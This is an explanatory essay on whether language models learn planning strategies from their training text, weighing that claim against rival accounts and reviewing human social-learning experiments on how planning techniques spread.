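# Planning strategies learned from text as a source of agentic capability in language models

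## The claim that models learn to plan from text

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text by training on more writing than anyone could read. Companies now run these models as agents. An agent receives a goal, takes an action such as running a program or sending an email, reads the result, and chooses what to do next. To do this for hours, a model has to plan in some sense, and researchers disagree about where that ability comes from. One proposal is that models learn it from the text they are trained on. People learn many planning methods from one another and write many of them down, so a model that learns to predict text may learn these methods along with grammar and facts.

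### Four things in one task

A sensible organiser of a conference on 12 June starts from that date and works backward. Speakers need the programme by early April to book cheap flights. Reviewers need a month with the submissions before that, so submissions close at the end of February. Authors want two months' notice, so the call for papers goes out before New Year. The resulting list of dates is a plan specific to this conference.

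The plan depends on knowledge of the world, such as how slow reviewers are. It also depends on a planning strategy, a reusable procedure for deciding what to do. Here the strategy is to start from the end state and ask what must be in place just before it, which also works for a wedding or a house move. Both depend on the more basic ability to look ahead, such as imagining what would happen if the call went out in February instead.

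Cognitive scientists usually use "planning" to mean looking ahead. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, define it as mentally simulating the consequences of possible actions and picking the one with the highest expected value. Nobody can do this exhaustively, because K options at each of N decisions give K^N possible sequences. Five options at each of eight decisions already give 390,625. People cope by dropping unpromising sequences early or by looking only a few steps ahead. A strategy such as working backward also helps, because it determines which few sequences to consider and in what order.

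Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, observed people's planning strategies separately from their plans. Participants moved a spider through a web of hidden rewards and paid a small fee for each click to uncover one, so the order of their clicks showed the order of their thinking. The largest rewards lay at the outer edge, so the best strategy was to plan backward, inspecting the possible endpoints first. The rewards changed on every trial, so participants could reuse this strategy but not a memorised route. People trained by a computer tutor that corrected their clicks, and not just their moves, planned backward on 97.7% of test trials, against 66.1% for people who practised without feedback. A second experiment tested transfer, the use of a strategy on tasks unlike those on which someone learned it, with a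 longer flight-planning game that had a different cover story. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is optimal, people who had practised with the tutor scored 74.6, and people who had practised without feedback scored 57.5.

Knowledge of the world is also distinct from strategy. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex the source code of several games and control tasks. The code specified the consequence of every action but not which actions to take. Codex had to derive decision rules, write them as a program and, on many tasks, revise the program after seeing how it performed. The programs matched or beat conventional machine learning methods that needed far more practice. How Codex acquired its skill at turning rules into good decisions is a separate question, of the kind at issue here.

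A self-improvement strategy is a reusable procedure for getting better at a task, as when the organiser keeps a list of everything that went wrong and reads it before starting on next year's conference. Agentic capability is the ability to pursue a goal through many actions, using their results to choose the next ones. The organiser shows it when she learns that the venue is full and then moves the date, recalculates the deadlines and warns the speakers. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper co-written by the philosopher Peter Railton, defines agency more broadly, as the capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents, and distinguishes several kinds and levels of it. Sending one email might count as agency in that sense, but it would be little evidence of agentic capability, which requires carrying on after the reply arrives.

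### Stages of training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Developers assemble a body of text, the corpus, and adjust the model to give a higher probability to each piece of text that actually comes next, by minimising the average of −log p(next piece | everything before it). Suppose the corpus contains the words "the conference is on 12 June, so the call for papers must go out by". A model that has learned to count back from a deadline will predict the date better than one that has learned only the vocabulary of conferences, which will spread its guesses over the whole calendar. Because training favours better predictions, there is reason to expect the model to learn some procedures, but this is not guaranteed, since cruder regularities may predict most of the text nearly as well.

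A base model is one that has been through pretraining only. Post-training covers everything later, including imitation of chosen examples and reinforcement learning. Many developers now add a stage between the two, called mid-training. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) describes this stage as a bridge, typically consisting of more prediction or imitation on better or more narrowly chosen data.

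In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and training makes its successful attempts more likely and its failed ones less likely. One common method weights each attempt by (r − μ)/σ, where r is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for attempts at the same problem. If four attempts out of sixteen succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, each success has a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all sixteen fail, every reward equals the mean and the attempts don't change the model. Because the method needs occasional successes, it depends heavily on what the base model can already do.

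Models now often write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is the easiest place to look for a planning strategy, because a model that works backward from a goal may do so in plain words.

### The argument in five premises

The case for text as a source of agentic capability runs as follows.

1. People acquire many of their planning strategies socially.
2. Text records those strategies.
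3. A model that learns to predict text learns them in a usable and transferable form.
4. Having them adds to agentic capability.
5. Changing the text would therefore change that capability.

Premise 5 is an inference from the other premises, and it does not quite follow, because a model might learn from text something it would otherwise have learned another way. Premise 1 is less essential than its position suggests. If everyone discovered backward planning alone and then wrote about it, models could still learn it from the writing. Premise 1 adds a reason to expect the written stock of strategies to be richer than anything a single learner would come up with. Some accounts claim much more than premise 1, treating ways of thinking as "cognitive gadgets" that people inherit socially, or holding that long-term planning is itself socially learned.

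If people arrived at a strategy with nobody to copy, that would be evidence against premise 1. Callaway and colleagues provide weak evidence of this kind. Their untutored participants planned backward on about two thirds of trials and got better at it with practice alone. But they were adults with years of experience with calendars and deadlines, and the game specifically rewarded planning backward. The evidence would be stronger if children, or people from places without such institutions, did the same.

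The worry about premise 2 is that people publish their plans but leave out the thinking behind them. A conference website, for example, gives the submission deadline but doesn't explain how the organizers chose it. A corpus could teach a strategy by describing the procedure or by showing someone carrying it out. If a survey of real corpora found very little of either, premise 2 would be doubtful. Wallis (2026), in *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language*, proposes that language models capture "cultural intelligence" from their data, and that some of their failures come from lacking a cognitive tool or the sequence of activities for using one. Wallis would look for the missing tools by studying how people actually solve problems together. Wallis does not test this proposal, but it is consistent with a written record that contains many strategies and omits others that people pass on face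 to face.

Premise 3 would be weaker if base models could not use a strategy under any prompt, or could use it only on problems worded like those in the corpus. Some results of this kind exist. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) notes that in 2023 tests, models trained without reinforcement learning consistently did badly on planning problems, including puzzles about stacking blocks, whereas OpenAI's later reasoning model o1 could solve such problems. The same paper notes that agents built on language models did well at practical planning tasks without reinforcement learning. The low scores alone therefore don't show that the early models lacked a strategy, since the failures may reflect the type of puzzle or mistakes in carrying out a procedure the models did have.

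A model could also have a strategy and gain nothing from it, for instance by writing a list of subgoals and then ignoring it. That would count against premise 4. Zhang, Cui and colleagues compared the same coding agent with and without the source code to measure what knowledge of the environment adds. A test of premise 4 would instead hold that knowledge fixed and vary the strategy. If the agent did equally well on long tasks regardless of strategy, the premise would fail.

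A model that never saw the relevant text but became just as capable after the rest of its training would be strong evidence against premise 5. Zhang, Neubig and Yue ran a similar test at small scale, using models with 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They put the same arithmetic in different settings, such as animals in zoos or teachers in schools. For one setting, they included only the simplest problems in pretraining, those with two operations, and varied how much of the pretraining text these made up. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on problems with up to twenty operations, in both that setting and a familiar one. The skill did not carry over to the rare setting when it had made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining text, but it did at 1%, even on the hardest problems.

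This result supports premise 5 but also limits it. The text mattered, but a small amount was enough, so a filter that left 1% of it in place would have changed little. The experiment also varied the setting of a problem rather than the strategy for solving it, so the amount of text needed may be different for planning.

### Two rival explanations

One rival account is that models invent their strategies during reinforcement learning. On this view, pretraining supplies language and general knowledge, and models work out how to act by trying things and seeing what succeeds. Silver and Sutton (2025) make the case most forcefully in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect agents to "discover strategies that might never occur to a human", and they doubt that human language is the best medium for thought. They add that a model that imitates humans inherits their errors along with their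 methods. An agent trained on the human reasoning of 5,000 years ago, for example, might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. Their examples of learning from experience include AlphaZero, which found new strategies in chess and Go, and AlphaProof, which started from around a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more.

The view has attracted investment. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investment programme, announced in April that it was backing Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build systems that discover knowledge from their own experience. The view also fits the general direction of the field. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report finds that efforts to improve models focus increasingly on post-training.

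The examples are weaker evidence than they look, though. AlphaZero's designers built look-ahead search into the program, so it discovered how to play chess, but not the idea of considering the opponent's replies. AlphaProof began with human proofs. *Select and Improve* (2026) cites earlier work that found "aha moments", in which a model stops and reconsiders, in base language models before any reinforcement learning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that one reinforcement learning recipe produced strong gains in Qwen models, whose mid-training was dense in reasoning, but failed entirely on Llama models, whose mid-training was not.

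Reinforcement learning can also produce strategies that a model did not learn in pretraining. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language of symbol replacements, so they knew exactly what its training data contained. Some problems were too long to solve one replacement at a time within the space allowed. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within sixteen attempts, using shortcuts that merged several replacements into one and had never appeared in its pretraining data.

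The shortcuts still depended on that data. When pretraining included the simplifying steps just as often but with fewer of them in a row, the shortcuts largely failed to develop. Reinforcement learning built something new from short runs of steps that the model had already learned by prediction. This is still largely consistent with the claim that models learn to plan from text, since the components came from the corpus, but it shows that a finished strategy need not appear there.

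The other rival explanation is that a large enough model may develop a general ability to plan from almost any rich text, so that no particular kind of writing matters much. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give this some support in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They looked for planning that a model does without writing anything down. Given a prompt such as "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" over "a" before it reaches "accountant". Among Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest did this reliably. It had a representation of "accountant" that was active before it wrote the article and made "an" more likely. When they switched off such representations, performance on the "an" cases fell. On rhyming couplets, however, even large models seldom planned far ahead.

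In these tests, look-ahead over a few words grew with model size. Knowing to work backward from a conference date is a very different skill, and a model could be good at one without being good at the other. Comparing sizes within one family also provides little evidence about the role of text, because it does not vary the text. Showing that text hardly matters would require models of equal size that learned from very different corpora and planned equally well.

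Model size alone does not seem to determine even short-range planning ability. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that signs of planning grew with scale in three model families, but their strength and location inside the model differed considerably between families. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) found planning on some programming tasks in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small model with about two billion parameters. On other tasks the model improvised, and no clear rule predicted which it would do.

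## How people pick up thinking techniques from one another

The argument's first premise is that people learn many of their planning strategies from one another. Most research on social learning concerns more tangible things, such as knots, boats and recipes. These spread and improve by cultural evolution, in which a population's knowledge and practices change as people learn from others and copy selectively. The claim that ways of thinking also spread like this is more controversial.

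### Ways of thinking as an inheritance

In *Enquire within* (2018), the Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that people inherit many of their mental processes socially, as they do behaviour, skills and artefacts. She calls the mental processes "mills" and what they produce "grist". Theorists of cultural evolution had explained the grist but largely neglected the mills. Her examples of socially inherited mills include language, imitation, an understanding of causes, and "mindreading", the ability to work out what other people believe and want. She calls these cognitive gadgets. Her opponents, mainly evolutionary psychologists, regard them as cognitive instincts, which genes specify in some detail and experience merely triggers.

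Heyes observes that adults in a given society end up with much the same mental abilities despite growing up in different circumstances, and that those abilities work reasonably well. If every child had to build an understanding of other minds alone, it would be a "staggering coincidence" for the results to match. Social inheritance would explain both facts, because children pick up the abilities from the people around them, and groups with better versions tend to last and grow. Genes still provide what Heyes calls a starter kit: a strong interest in other people, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and powerful general-purpose learning and memory.

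Heyes's clearest example is reading. *Cecelia Heyes's Cognitive Gadgets* (Gerrans, 2023), a review of her book on the subject, points out that skilled reading is specialised and has its own circuitry in the brain, features that evolutionary psychologists often treat as signs of an innate ability. But children learn to read through long and expensive teaching, by associating letters with sounds, and the circuitry would disappear from a society that stopped teaching reading. These features therefore can't show on their own that an ability is innate. We need separate evidence to tell whether imitation or mindreading develops the way reading does.

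The evidence increasingly supports Heyes's view that people learn to imitate rather than being born with an instinct for it. Psychologists used to believe that newborns copy adults who stick out their tongues, which suggested an instinct, but a large study in 2016 found that newborns do not imitate. Gerrans explains that babies stick out their tongues when they are excited, and seeing a nearby face do the same excites them. Some researchers also thought that "mirror neurons", brain cells that fire both when a monkey reaches for something and when it sees someone else reach, provided a built-in mechanism for imitation. However, the same cells in macaques respond to the sound of a food container opening, which suggests that they pick up associations from experience. Heyes and her collaborators also tested for an imitation instinct in people by comparing how easily they learn to link a movement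 they see with the same movement or with a different one. An instinct should make the mismatched links harder to learn and easier to unlearn. Heyes concluded that imitation is a form of ordinary associative learning.

Of the abilities Heyes discusses, metacognition, or thinking about thinking, is the closest to a planning strategy. She is interested in the rules people use to decide whom to copy. Other animals also have copying preferences; vervet monkeys, for example, are more inclined to copy females. Heyes thinks simple attention and association can produce these preferences. People can also hold a rule consciously, such as "when building a boat, copy the boat-builder with the largest fleet". This rule works because boats that sink don't stay in a fleet, so a novice can follow it without knowing what makes a good hull. Because people can put the rule into words, they can pass it on, and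 it can sum up what many people have learned over a long time.

A rule like this fits the definition of a planning strategy, so if people learn it from one another, premise 1 is true of at least one kind of strategy. Heyes cites studies in which copying habits differ between societies, as she would expect. She also suggests that groups with more precise rules did better and produced offspring groups with the same rules, but she does not test this.

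### The nativist objections

The main objection to Heyes, known as the poverty of the stimulus, is that children see and hear too little to account for what they come to know, so some of that knowledge must be innate. Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky give examples such as "he said he did not order either pasta or sushi". English-speaking and Mandarin-speaking children process such sentences in the same way, which these linguists take as evidence of a shared innate grammar. Their critics reply that the speech children hear contains enough examples for a general-purpose learner to work out the rules. Heyes adds that Chomsky's theory of universal grammar has shrunk so far that it is now either untestable or indistinguishable from the alternatives.

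Mindreading is harder for Heyes to explain by social learning. Suppose someone sees a toy in one place and leaves, and the toy is moved before they return. Very young infants and chimpanzees look towards the old place, as if they knew what the person believed. Children cannot explain a false belief until about the start of primary school, and infants show this ability so much earlier that social learning would have had little time to produce it. Heyes answers that infants merely associate the person with the place where they last saw that person looking, and recall that place when the person returns. She calls this "submentalising". Gerrans observes that researchers must then work out separately which associations explain each experiment, which can seem ad hoc to people who prefer one unified theory. But if association is enough to explain the results, there is no need to credit infants with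 anything more.

Gerrans also considers language models, because they are general-purpose learners with no built-in grammar. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could handle complex syntax and passed classic mindreading tests about as often as seven-year-old children. Other researchers had found patterns inside an earlier model that matched syntactic categories nativists thought such a learner could not acquire. These results weaken the claim that the structure cannot be learned from examples. They are weaker evidence about how children learn, since a model is trained on far more words than a child hears.

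Premise 1 doesn't depend on who is right in this argument. People could be born with a grammar and still learn to plan backward from a deadline the way they learn long division. But if Heyes is right, people acquire more than particular techniques through social learning, perhaps even the ability to plan at all.

### The collective brain

Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, credit populations more than individual reasoning. They call a community of people who learn from one another a "collective brain". Their evidence includes the many inventions that several people made independently, such as calculus and the telephone. If the ideas needed for an invention were already circulating, somebody was likely to combine them. On this account, the rate of innovation depends on how many people there are, how well connected they are and how differently they think. The same person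 will therefore seem more creative in a larger population.

In one set of laboratory experiments, people learned to tie rock-climbing knots or to reproduce a picture with photo-editing software, then passed on what they knew to the next group. Some could learn from several members of the previous group and others from fewer. After ten rounds, the worst performer with several teachers was better than the best performer with fewer. The people with several teachers had learned from the best performers and combined what different people had got right.

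Henrich and Muthukrishna also report that patents per person in American counties doubled in the two decades after a railway arrived. This is less convincing on its own, because railways also brought customers and money. More connection is not always better. Henrich and Muthukrishna think a very well-connected population can settle on an early success and neglect alternatives that would have turned out better. Electric cars, for example, made up more than a third of American car production in 1900 but almost vanished after Ford's Model T appeared in 1908.

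They disagree with Heyes less than it first appears, because they also believe that culture changes how people think. Many societies traditionally counted "1, 2, 3, many", while others used parts of the body to count up to 10, 12, 17 or 28. With modern numerals, fractions and algebra, a schoolchild can solve problems that the cleverest people in earlier societies could not have solved. The child works alone, but uses techniques that a large population took thousands of years to develop.

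The two accounts differ more over genes. Heyes says theorists in Henrich's tradition regard the abilities behind social learning as genetic adaptations, whereas she thinks people learn many of these abilities too. Henrich and Muthukrishna do hold that natural selection enlarged the human brain more for learning from others and teaching them than for solving problems alone. On either account, most of the techniques a person uses would come from other people.

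Difficult techniques ought then to be fragile, since they survive only if somebody in each generation manages to learn them.

### Passing on a way to sort

In 2022, Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues tested this in *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, using a technique that consists entirely of deciding what to do next. Each participant had to put six images into a hidden correct order. Participants could compare two images at a time, and the images swapped places if they were in the wrong order. The fewer comparisons a participant needed, the higher the score, up to a theoretical maximum of 1.

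The experiment involved 3,450 people in 20 populations, each with 12 generations of 15 people. The first generation worked alone. People in later generations could each choose up to three teachers from a sample of eight members of the previous generation. In half of the populations, they could see how well those eight had scored, so they could choose whom to copy by performance, which is called selective social learning. In the other half, the scores were hidden. Each participant left a demonstration and a written description for the next generation, and had a financial incentive to make them helpful.

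Participants rediscovered several procedures that computer scientists already knew, most commonly selection sort and gnome sort. Selection sort compares the first place with every later place, then the second place with every later place, and so on. Gnome sort compares neighbours. When two neighbours swap, it keeps comparing the item that moved towards the start with the one before it until a pair fails to swap, and then resumes where it left off.

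| Comparison | Selection sort | Gnome sort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Places 1 and 2 swap: A B D C | Places 1 and 2 swap: A B D C |
| 2 | Places 1 and 3 stay | Places 2 and 3 stay |
| 3 | Places 1 and 4 stay | Places 3 and 4 swap: A B C D |
| 4 | Places 2 and 3 stay | Places 2 and 3 stay: finished |
| 5 | Places 2 and 4 stay | |
| 6 | Places 3 and 4 swap: A B C D | |

Selection sort makes the same comparisons regardless of their results. With six images it always needs 15, for a score of 0.55. Gnome sort uses the result of each comparison to choose the next one, so it needs between 5 and 15, and about 11 on average over all possible starting orders. But the person using it has to remember where each sweep began.

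People who worked alone scored 0.33 on average. Those who learned from others without seeing their teachers' scores averaged 0.399, and those who could choose successful teachers averaged 0.493. Both kinds of population that learned from others improved over time, averaging 0.433 and 0.514 respectively in the last four generations. Scores varied widely within every group, so many people who learned without seeing scores did better than some who could choose successful teachers.

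The two kinds of population also ended up using different procedures, which the averages don't show. Of the 150 people who worked alone, 26 used selection sort and 20 used gnome sort, so neither was far ahead at the start. Selection sort spread at first in both kinds of population. It kept spreading where people couldn't see scores, and dominated nine of those ten populations by the end. In the ten populations where people could see scores, selection sort began to decline after the third generation, and gnome sort came to dominate eight. More than half of the people in those populations used gnome sort in the last two generations.

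Gnome sort was hard to pass on. Of the people who learned from a high scorer, 64.9% did not become high scorers themselves. At that rate, each expert needs about three learners to leave one successor, not counting people who rediscover the technique. When people could not see scores, they had no reason to prefer learning from gnome sorters, so the procedure that was easier to learn prevailed. When scores were visible, learners sought out gnome sorters, who then had enough pupils to make up for the failures. In these populations, 85.2% of high scorers had learned from another high scorer.

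Practice might explain some of this, because later generations built on more accumulated attempts. To check, Thompson and colleagues had people work alone for 52 trials, the equivalent of four generations. These people did worse than those who chose their teachers but better than those who copied blindly.

The artificial task gave every potential teacher an exact score, but in ordinary life it is much harder to tell who is good at planning. A conference may go well because of the organiser's methods, or because the venue was good and nobody fell ill.

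### A faster wheel

A population can also improve a technique that its members do not fully understand. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, by a rival team in Lyon, recounts an experiment with French university students that Maxime Derex and three colleagues published in 2019. Participants tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. They worked in chains of five, with five attempts each. Everyone after the first saw the previous person's last two arrangements and the resulting speeds.

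The wheel's average speed rose from about 124 metres an hour on the first person's last attempt to about 146 on the fifth person's, against a maximum of about 154. After their attempts, participants predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The fifth person in a chain did no better at this than the first, and both averaged about four and a half correct answers.

In a second version, participants also wrote down a theory for the next person. This did not noticeably change the wheel's speed, which depends on how close the weights are to the centre and whether they are balanced. Most people who received a useful theory received one that covered only one of these factors. They experimented less with the other factor and understood it less well than people who received no theory.

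The Lyon team doubted the test of understanding because, for each pair of wheels, it offered a "no difference" option that was always wrong. People who expected each answer to be right about equally often might have chosen that option a third of the time, which could have hidden what they knew. The team rebuilt the wheel, wrote new tests without that option and added a control group that never used the wheel. This time, understanding improved along with speed.

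Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a third version in Gothenburg with 90 people. They also removed the "no difference" option, but test scores still rose only slightly and were unrelated to wheel speed. The written theories did improve over the first four generations, and people with faster wheels wrote better ones. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the test was flawed because it involved comparing wheels, while participants had practised building them.

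These criticisms undermine the claim that understanding did not improve. They do not show that better understanding made the wheels faster, because people may write better theories after seeing faster wheels. Derex's central point was only that a technology can improve without a matching gain in understanding, which remains plausible.

People could also pick up planning techniques without understanding them. A new conference organiser might reuse her predecessor's timetable for years without knowing why the call for papers goes out before New Year. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* accepts that people can pass on techniques in this way, such as the steps for preparing manioc, a starchy root, but argues that they are then at a disadvantage when they have to adapt the technique to new circumstances.

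### A strategy from a machine

If people can pick up a strategy they would not have thought of, the strategy need not come from a person. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested this with a game. Each of 1,155 participants moved through networks of linked nodes, gaining or losing points with every move. Players who always took the best immediate reward could earn up to 2,000 points in ten moves. The best strategy was to accept three early losses of 50 points each to reach moves worth 400 points each, for a total of up to 2,650. The researchers expected few participants to find it, because people tend to avoid losses.

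The experiment had 30 populations of eight players and five generations. In half of the populations, three of the first-generation players were computer programs that had found the best strategy through about five minutes of reinforcement learning. Later players saw the average scores of five members of the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

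In the populations without machines, only one person out of 600 found the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the populations with machines, 90% of the first people to choose a teacher chose a machine. The strategy lasted through every later generation in nine of these 15 populations, even after the machines had gone. In the other six, it spread and then died out. No player saw the same network twice, so people had to learn the strategy rather than memorise a route.

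The result is evidence both for and against the importance of human culture. A program discovered the strategy by trial and error, without human examples or looking ahead, much as Silver and Sutton would predict. People then learned it from the machines and preserved it by copying one another. However, the lead of the populations with machines shrank from about 405 points in the first generation of learners to about 229 in the last.

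The study has since appeared in Nature Communications. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026) describes it as evidence of a two-way exchange in which language models learn from human writing and people can learn from what machines discover.

### What keeps a technique going

Brinkmann and colleagues also ran a simulation to find out when such a strategy would last. They varied how hard it was to discover and to pass on, and gave machines a discovery rate a thousand times higher than people's. When the simulated people copied whoever had scored best, a few machines at the start could establish a strategy that people would hardly ever have found, but adding machines made no lasting difference when people copied at random. Even with selective copying, the strategy had to be reasonably easy to learn. In pilot experiments with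 real people, strategies that needed long, precise sequences of moves did not last.

Selection by success also requires that learners can choose between people who do things differently. In one of the Gothenburg conditions, participants passed on their two best wheels instead of their last two, which made little difference to the results. But each participant had only one predecessor to learn from, whereas learners in the sorting experiment could pass over a poor teacher for someone with a better method.

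Once people have chosen a good teacher, watching seems to help more than reading. In a follow-up study, Thompson and colleagues found that people learned the complex sorting procedures mainly from demonstrations, although written descriptions also helped. This is probably because gnome sort is awkward to put into words, while a demonstration shows exactly what to do after a swap and after a failure to swap. In the network game, players never saw one another's written strategies. They watched a recording of the teacher's moves, repeated them, and then tried the network themselves. About 30% to 50% of the people in the populations with machines could afterwards write down the idea of accepting losses, so demonstration had given many of them an explicit strategy.

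People can learn a technique from someone who is absent or not trying to teach. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, a study in which people made baskets, concludes that teaching is useful but not essential. People may be able to work out how someone made a simple object, and what it was for, by examining it. This becomes less likely as the object gets more complicated. A finished plan may be particularly hard to learn from in this way because it shows few traces of the options the planner rejected.

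Learners also need feedback from their own attempts. Even the people who sorted images alone improved with practice, and the network players could compare their result with the teacher's after every attempt. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues, 2026) used simulations to examine how copying and feedback work together. The simulated learners searched for rewards in a grid of 100 squares with walls. They had ten rounds in which they could watch an expert that had already practised for 120 rounds, then ten rounds alone. They never tried to infer what the expert wanted or believed.

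Some of these learners tended to move towards the expert, giving a weight of ω to following it and 1 − ω to their own judgement. Others added a bonus to the value of any move they saw the expert make. Keßler and colleagues tried both methods with "model-free" learners, which remembered only how rewarding each move had been, and "model-based" learners, which also built a map of where each move led and used it to rehearse imaginary moves between real ones.

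Every learner that watched an expert did better in the first ten rounds than the best learner without one. The model-based learners also ended up with maps more like the expert's, although they had seen only its moves. Copying led them to useful parts of the grid, which they then mapped from their own experience. When the researchers swapped two of the rewards, the model-based learners soon recovered.

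These learners acquired knowledge of the grid. The researchers had built in the ability to plan with it, so the simulations do not show that copying can teach someone how to plan. Keßler and colleagues also did not test people, or change the walls to see whether the knowledge would still be useful. But their results suggest that a learner can gain more from a demonstration than the moves it contains, if it can make good use of its own experience. The model-free learners that followed the expert could not do this, and once the expert had gone, they did worse than model-free learners that had never had one.

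## Whether long-term planning is itself socially learned

In *Social agency*, an essay drafted in January 2023 and published with additions in 2026, Elias Schmied argues that people learn from one another how to make long-term plans at all. This takes premise 1 about as far as it can go. Many people instead assume that the brain can already plan and that culture gives it better facts and methods to plan with, which is much how Keßler and colleagues built their simulated learners. Schmied's essay is a sketch, in which he left out most of his usual hedges on purpose and admitted that he barely knows the relevant fields.

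### Schmied's argument

Schmied thinks long-term planning is a set of separate behaviours that people learn from others and use when a situation brings them to mind. He is arguing against a common account of how intelligent agents develop, in which reflexes generalise into rules of thumb and rules of thumb into an all-purpose method of planning. In this account, a baby learns to move its arms, then to grasp nearby objects, and eventually uses the same machinery to choose a career. Schmied doubts that the last step, from rules of thumb to an all-purpose method, ever happens.

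Schmied's plainest example is a teenager who is about to leave school and starts looking at universities. Looking at universities is what people do at that age, and the teenager has probably not compared possible lives and worked back from the best one. He extends this to people who are unusually good at getting things done. They have more habits to draw on, such as taking small doubts seriously, and they acquired these habits because they wanted to be diligent or impressive.

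Schmied limits the claim to long-term plans because of the credit assignment problem. To learn from a reward, a learner has to work out which earlier action earned it. This is easy for someone reaching for a cup, who finds out within a second whether it worked, but much harder for someone choosing a degree, who finds out years later, after thousands of other choices. Schmied thinks the brain never solves the problem over such delays. Approval from other people comes much sooner. A parent may praise a child for drawing up a revision timetable months before any exam result shows whether it helped. People also tend to copy those who succeed, so habits that happen to serve long-term goals spread, much as gnome sort did among learners who could see scores.

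Schmied infers that there is no simple core of agency, meaning no single mechanism that can pursue any goal it receives. This doesn't quite follow, because a skill can be both socially learned and general. People learn long division from teachers, and it works on any pair of numbers. One commenter on the essay suggested that the core exists but consists of a few general habits, such as checking one's reasoning, which people may get from primary-school teachers who tell them to check their work.

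In one of the 2026 additions, Schmied applies the argument to language models. He accepts that current models are agentic, since they pursue goals through complicated programming tasks, generate new options and break tasks into parts. He thinks they do this by imitating human planning patterns, and that post-training reinforces the right ones. This behaviour fits his account but is weak evidence for it, because a model that had developed a general planning algorithm would also break tasks into parts.

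### Ordering a cake

The essay's main example comes from Steven Byrnes, a researcher who applies neuroscience to AI safety. Byrnes once ate a slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish cream cake, and has wanted another ever since. He could order one a week in advance.

Byrnes thinks the brain plans using a learned model of the world. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises his account, which divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and hippocampus, builds the model, generates possible plans and predicts how well each will work. The steering subsystem supplies innate drives such as hunger and uses them to train the learning subsystem. So when Byrnes thinks of ordering a cake, his model predicts that he will eat it, he finds that prospect attractive, and he places the order.

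Schmied thinks the explanation is simpler. In his view, Byrnes can vividly imagine eating the cake, but the rest is a story in words, "if I order food, food will arrive in a week", and a habit of ordering ahead, both of which Byrnes learned from other people. Schmied likes cake too but has never thought of ordering food a week in advance, which he takes as a sign that he never picked up the habit. He also asks how a brain could learn from experience that ordering leads to cake when the cake arrives a week later.

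The delay is a smaller problem for Byrnes than Schmied suggests. A person with a model of the world doesn't need to have been rewarded for ordering cake before. They can work out that ordering will succeed because they already know that shops take orders and deliver on the date requested. Schmied can fairly reply that people usually learn such facts by hearing them from others. But in that case culture has supplied knowledge of the world, and the person still has to combine that knowledge into a plan.

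The same difficulty comes up in an exchange below the essay, in which a reader described how he had planned a move to Britain. He chose a type of visa, worked out when he would need it to make other trips, and concluded that he had to ask his supervisor for a particular graduation date. He estimated his chances from other applicants' accounts on Reddit, and wrote his application to suit an official who would mark it against a rubric. Schmied replied that the reader must have absorbed the relevant facts and ideas because he wanted to be a person who knows how to get things done. Schmied said that he himself had often heard the name of the Congo's capital but couldn't recall it because he had never cared enough. The reader found this baffling and called it "an epicycle", an extra assumption that rescues a theory from evidence against it.

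Schmied's reply might explain why the reader knew about visas and took so much trouble, but not how he fitted the dates together. He may have learned the general technique of working backward from a deadline, but he still had to apply it to a combination of dates that nobody had shown him.

Another commenter pointed out that "social learning" can mean learning a behaviour from others or learning whatever behaviour wins approval. Premise 1 requires only the first. Byrnes accepts a good deal of both, since he thinks people imitate others because they want to, sometimes out of admiration and sometimes because they have seen how to get something they want, such as an apple. He and Schmied disagree about what happens in the brain after the copying.

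### Planning without a teacher

In a footnote, Schmied imagines an animal as clever as a human but with less innate interest in approval. He expects it would become very good at moving around and meeting its immediate needs but would never develop general planning. Real animals differ from this one in many ways, but they show how much planning is possible with little or no culture.

Rats look ahead over short distances. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe recordings from the hippocampus, where particular cells fire when a rat is in particular places. When the rat pauses at a fork in a maze, these cells fire in sequence along the paths ahead, and the sequences closely match where it then goes. Much older experiments found that rats which had explored a maze freely could later use what they had learned to reach a goal, though no other rat had taught them to do so.

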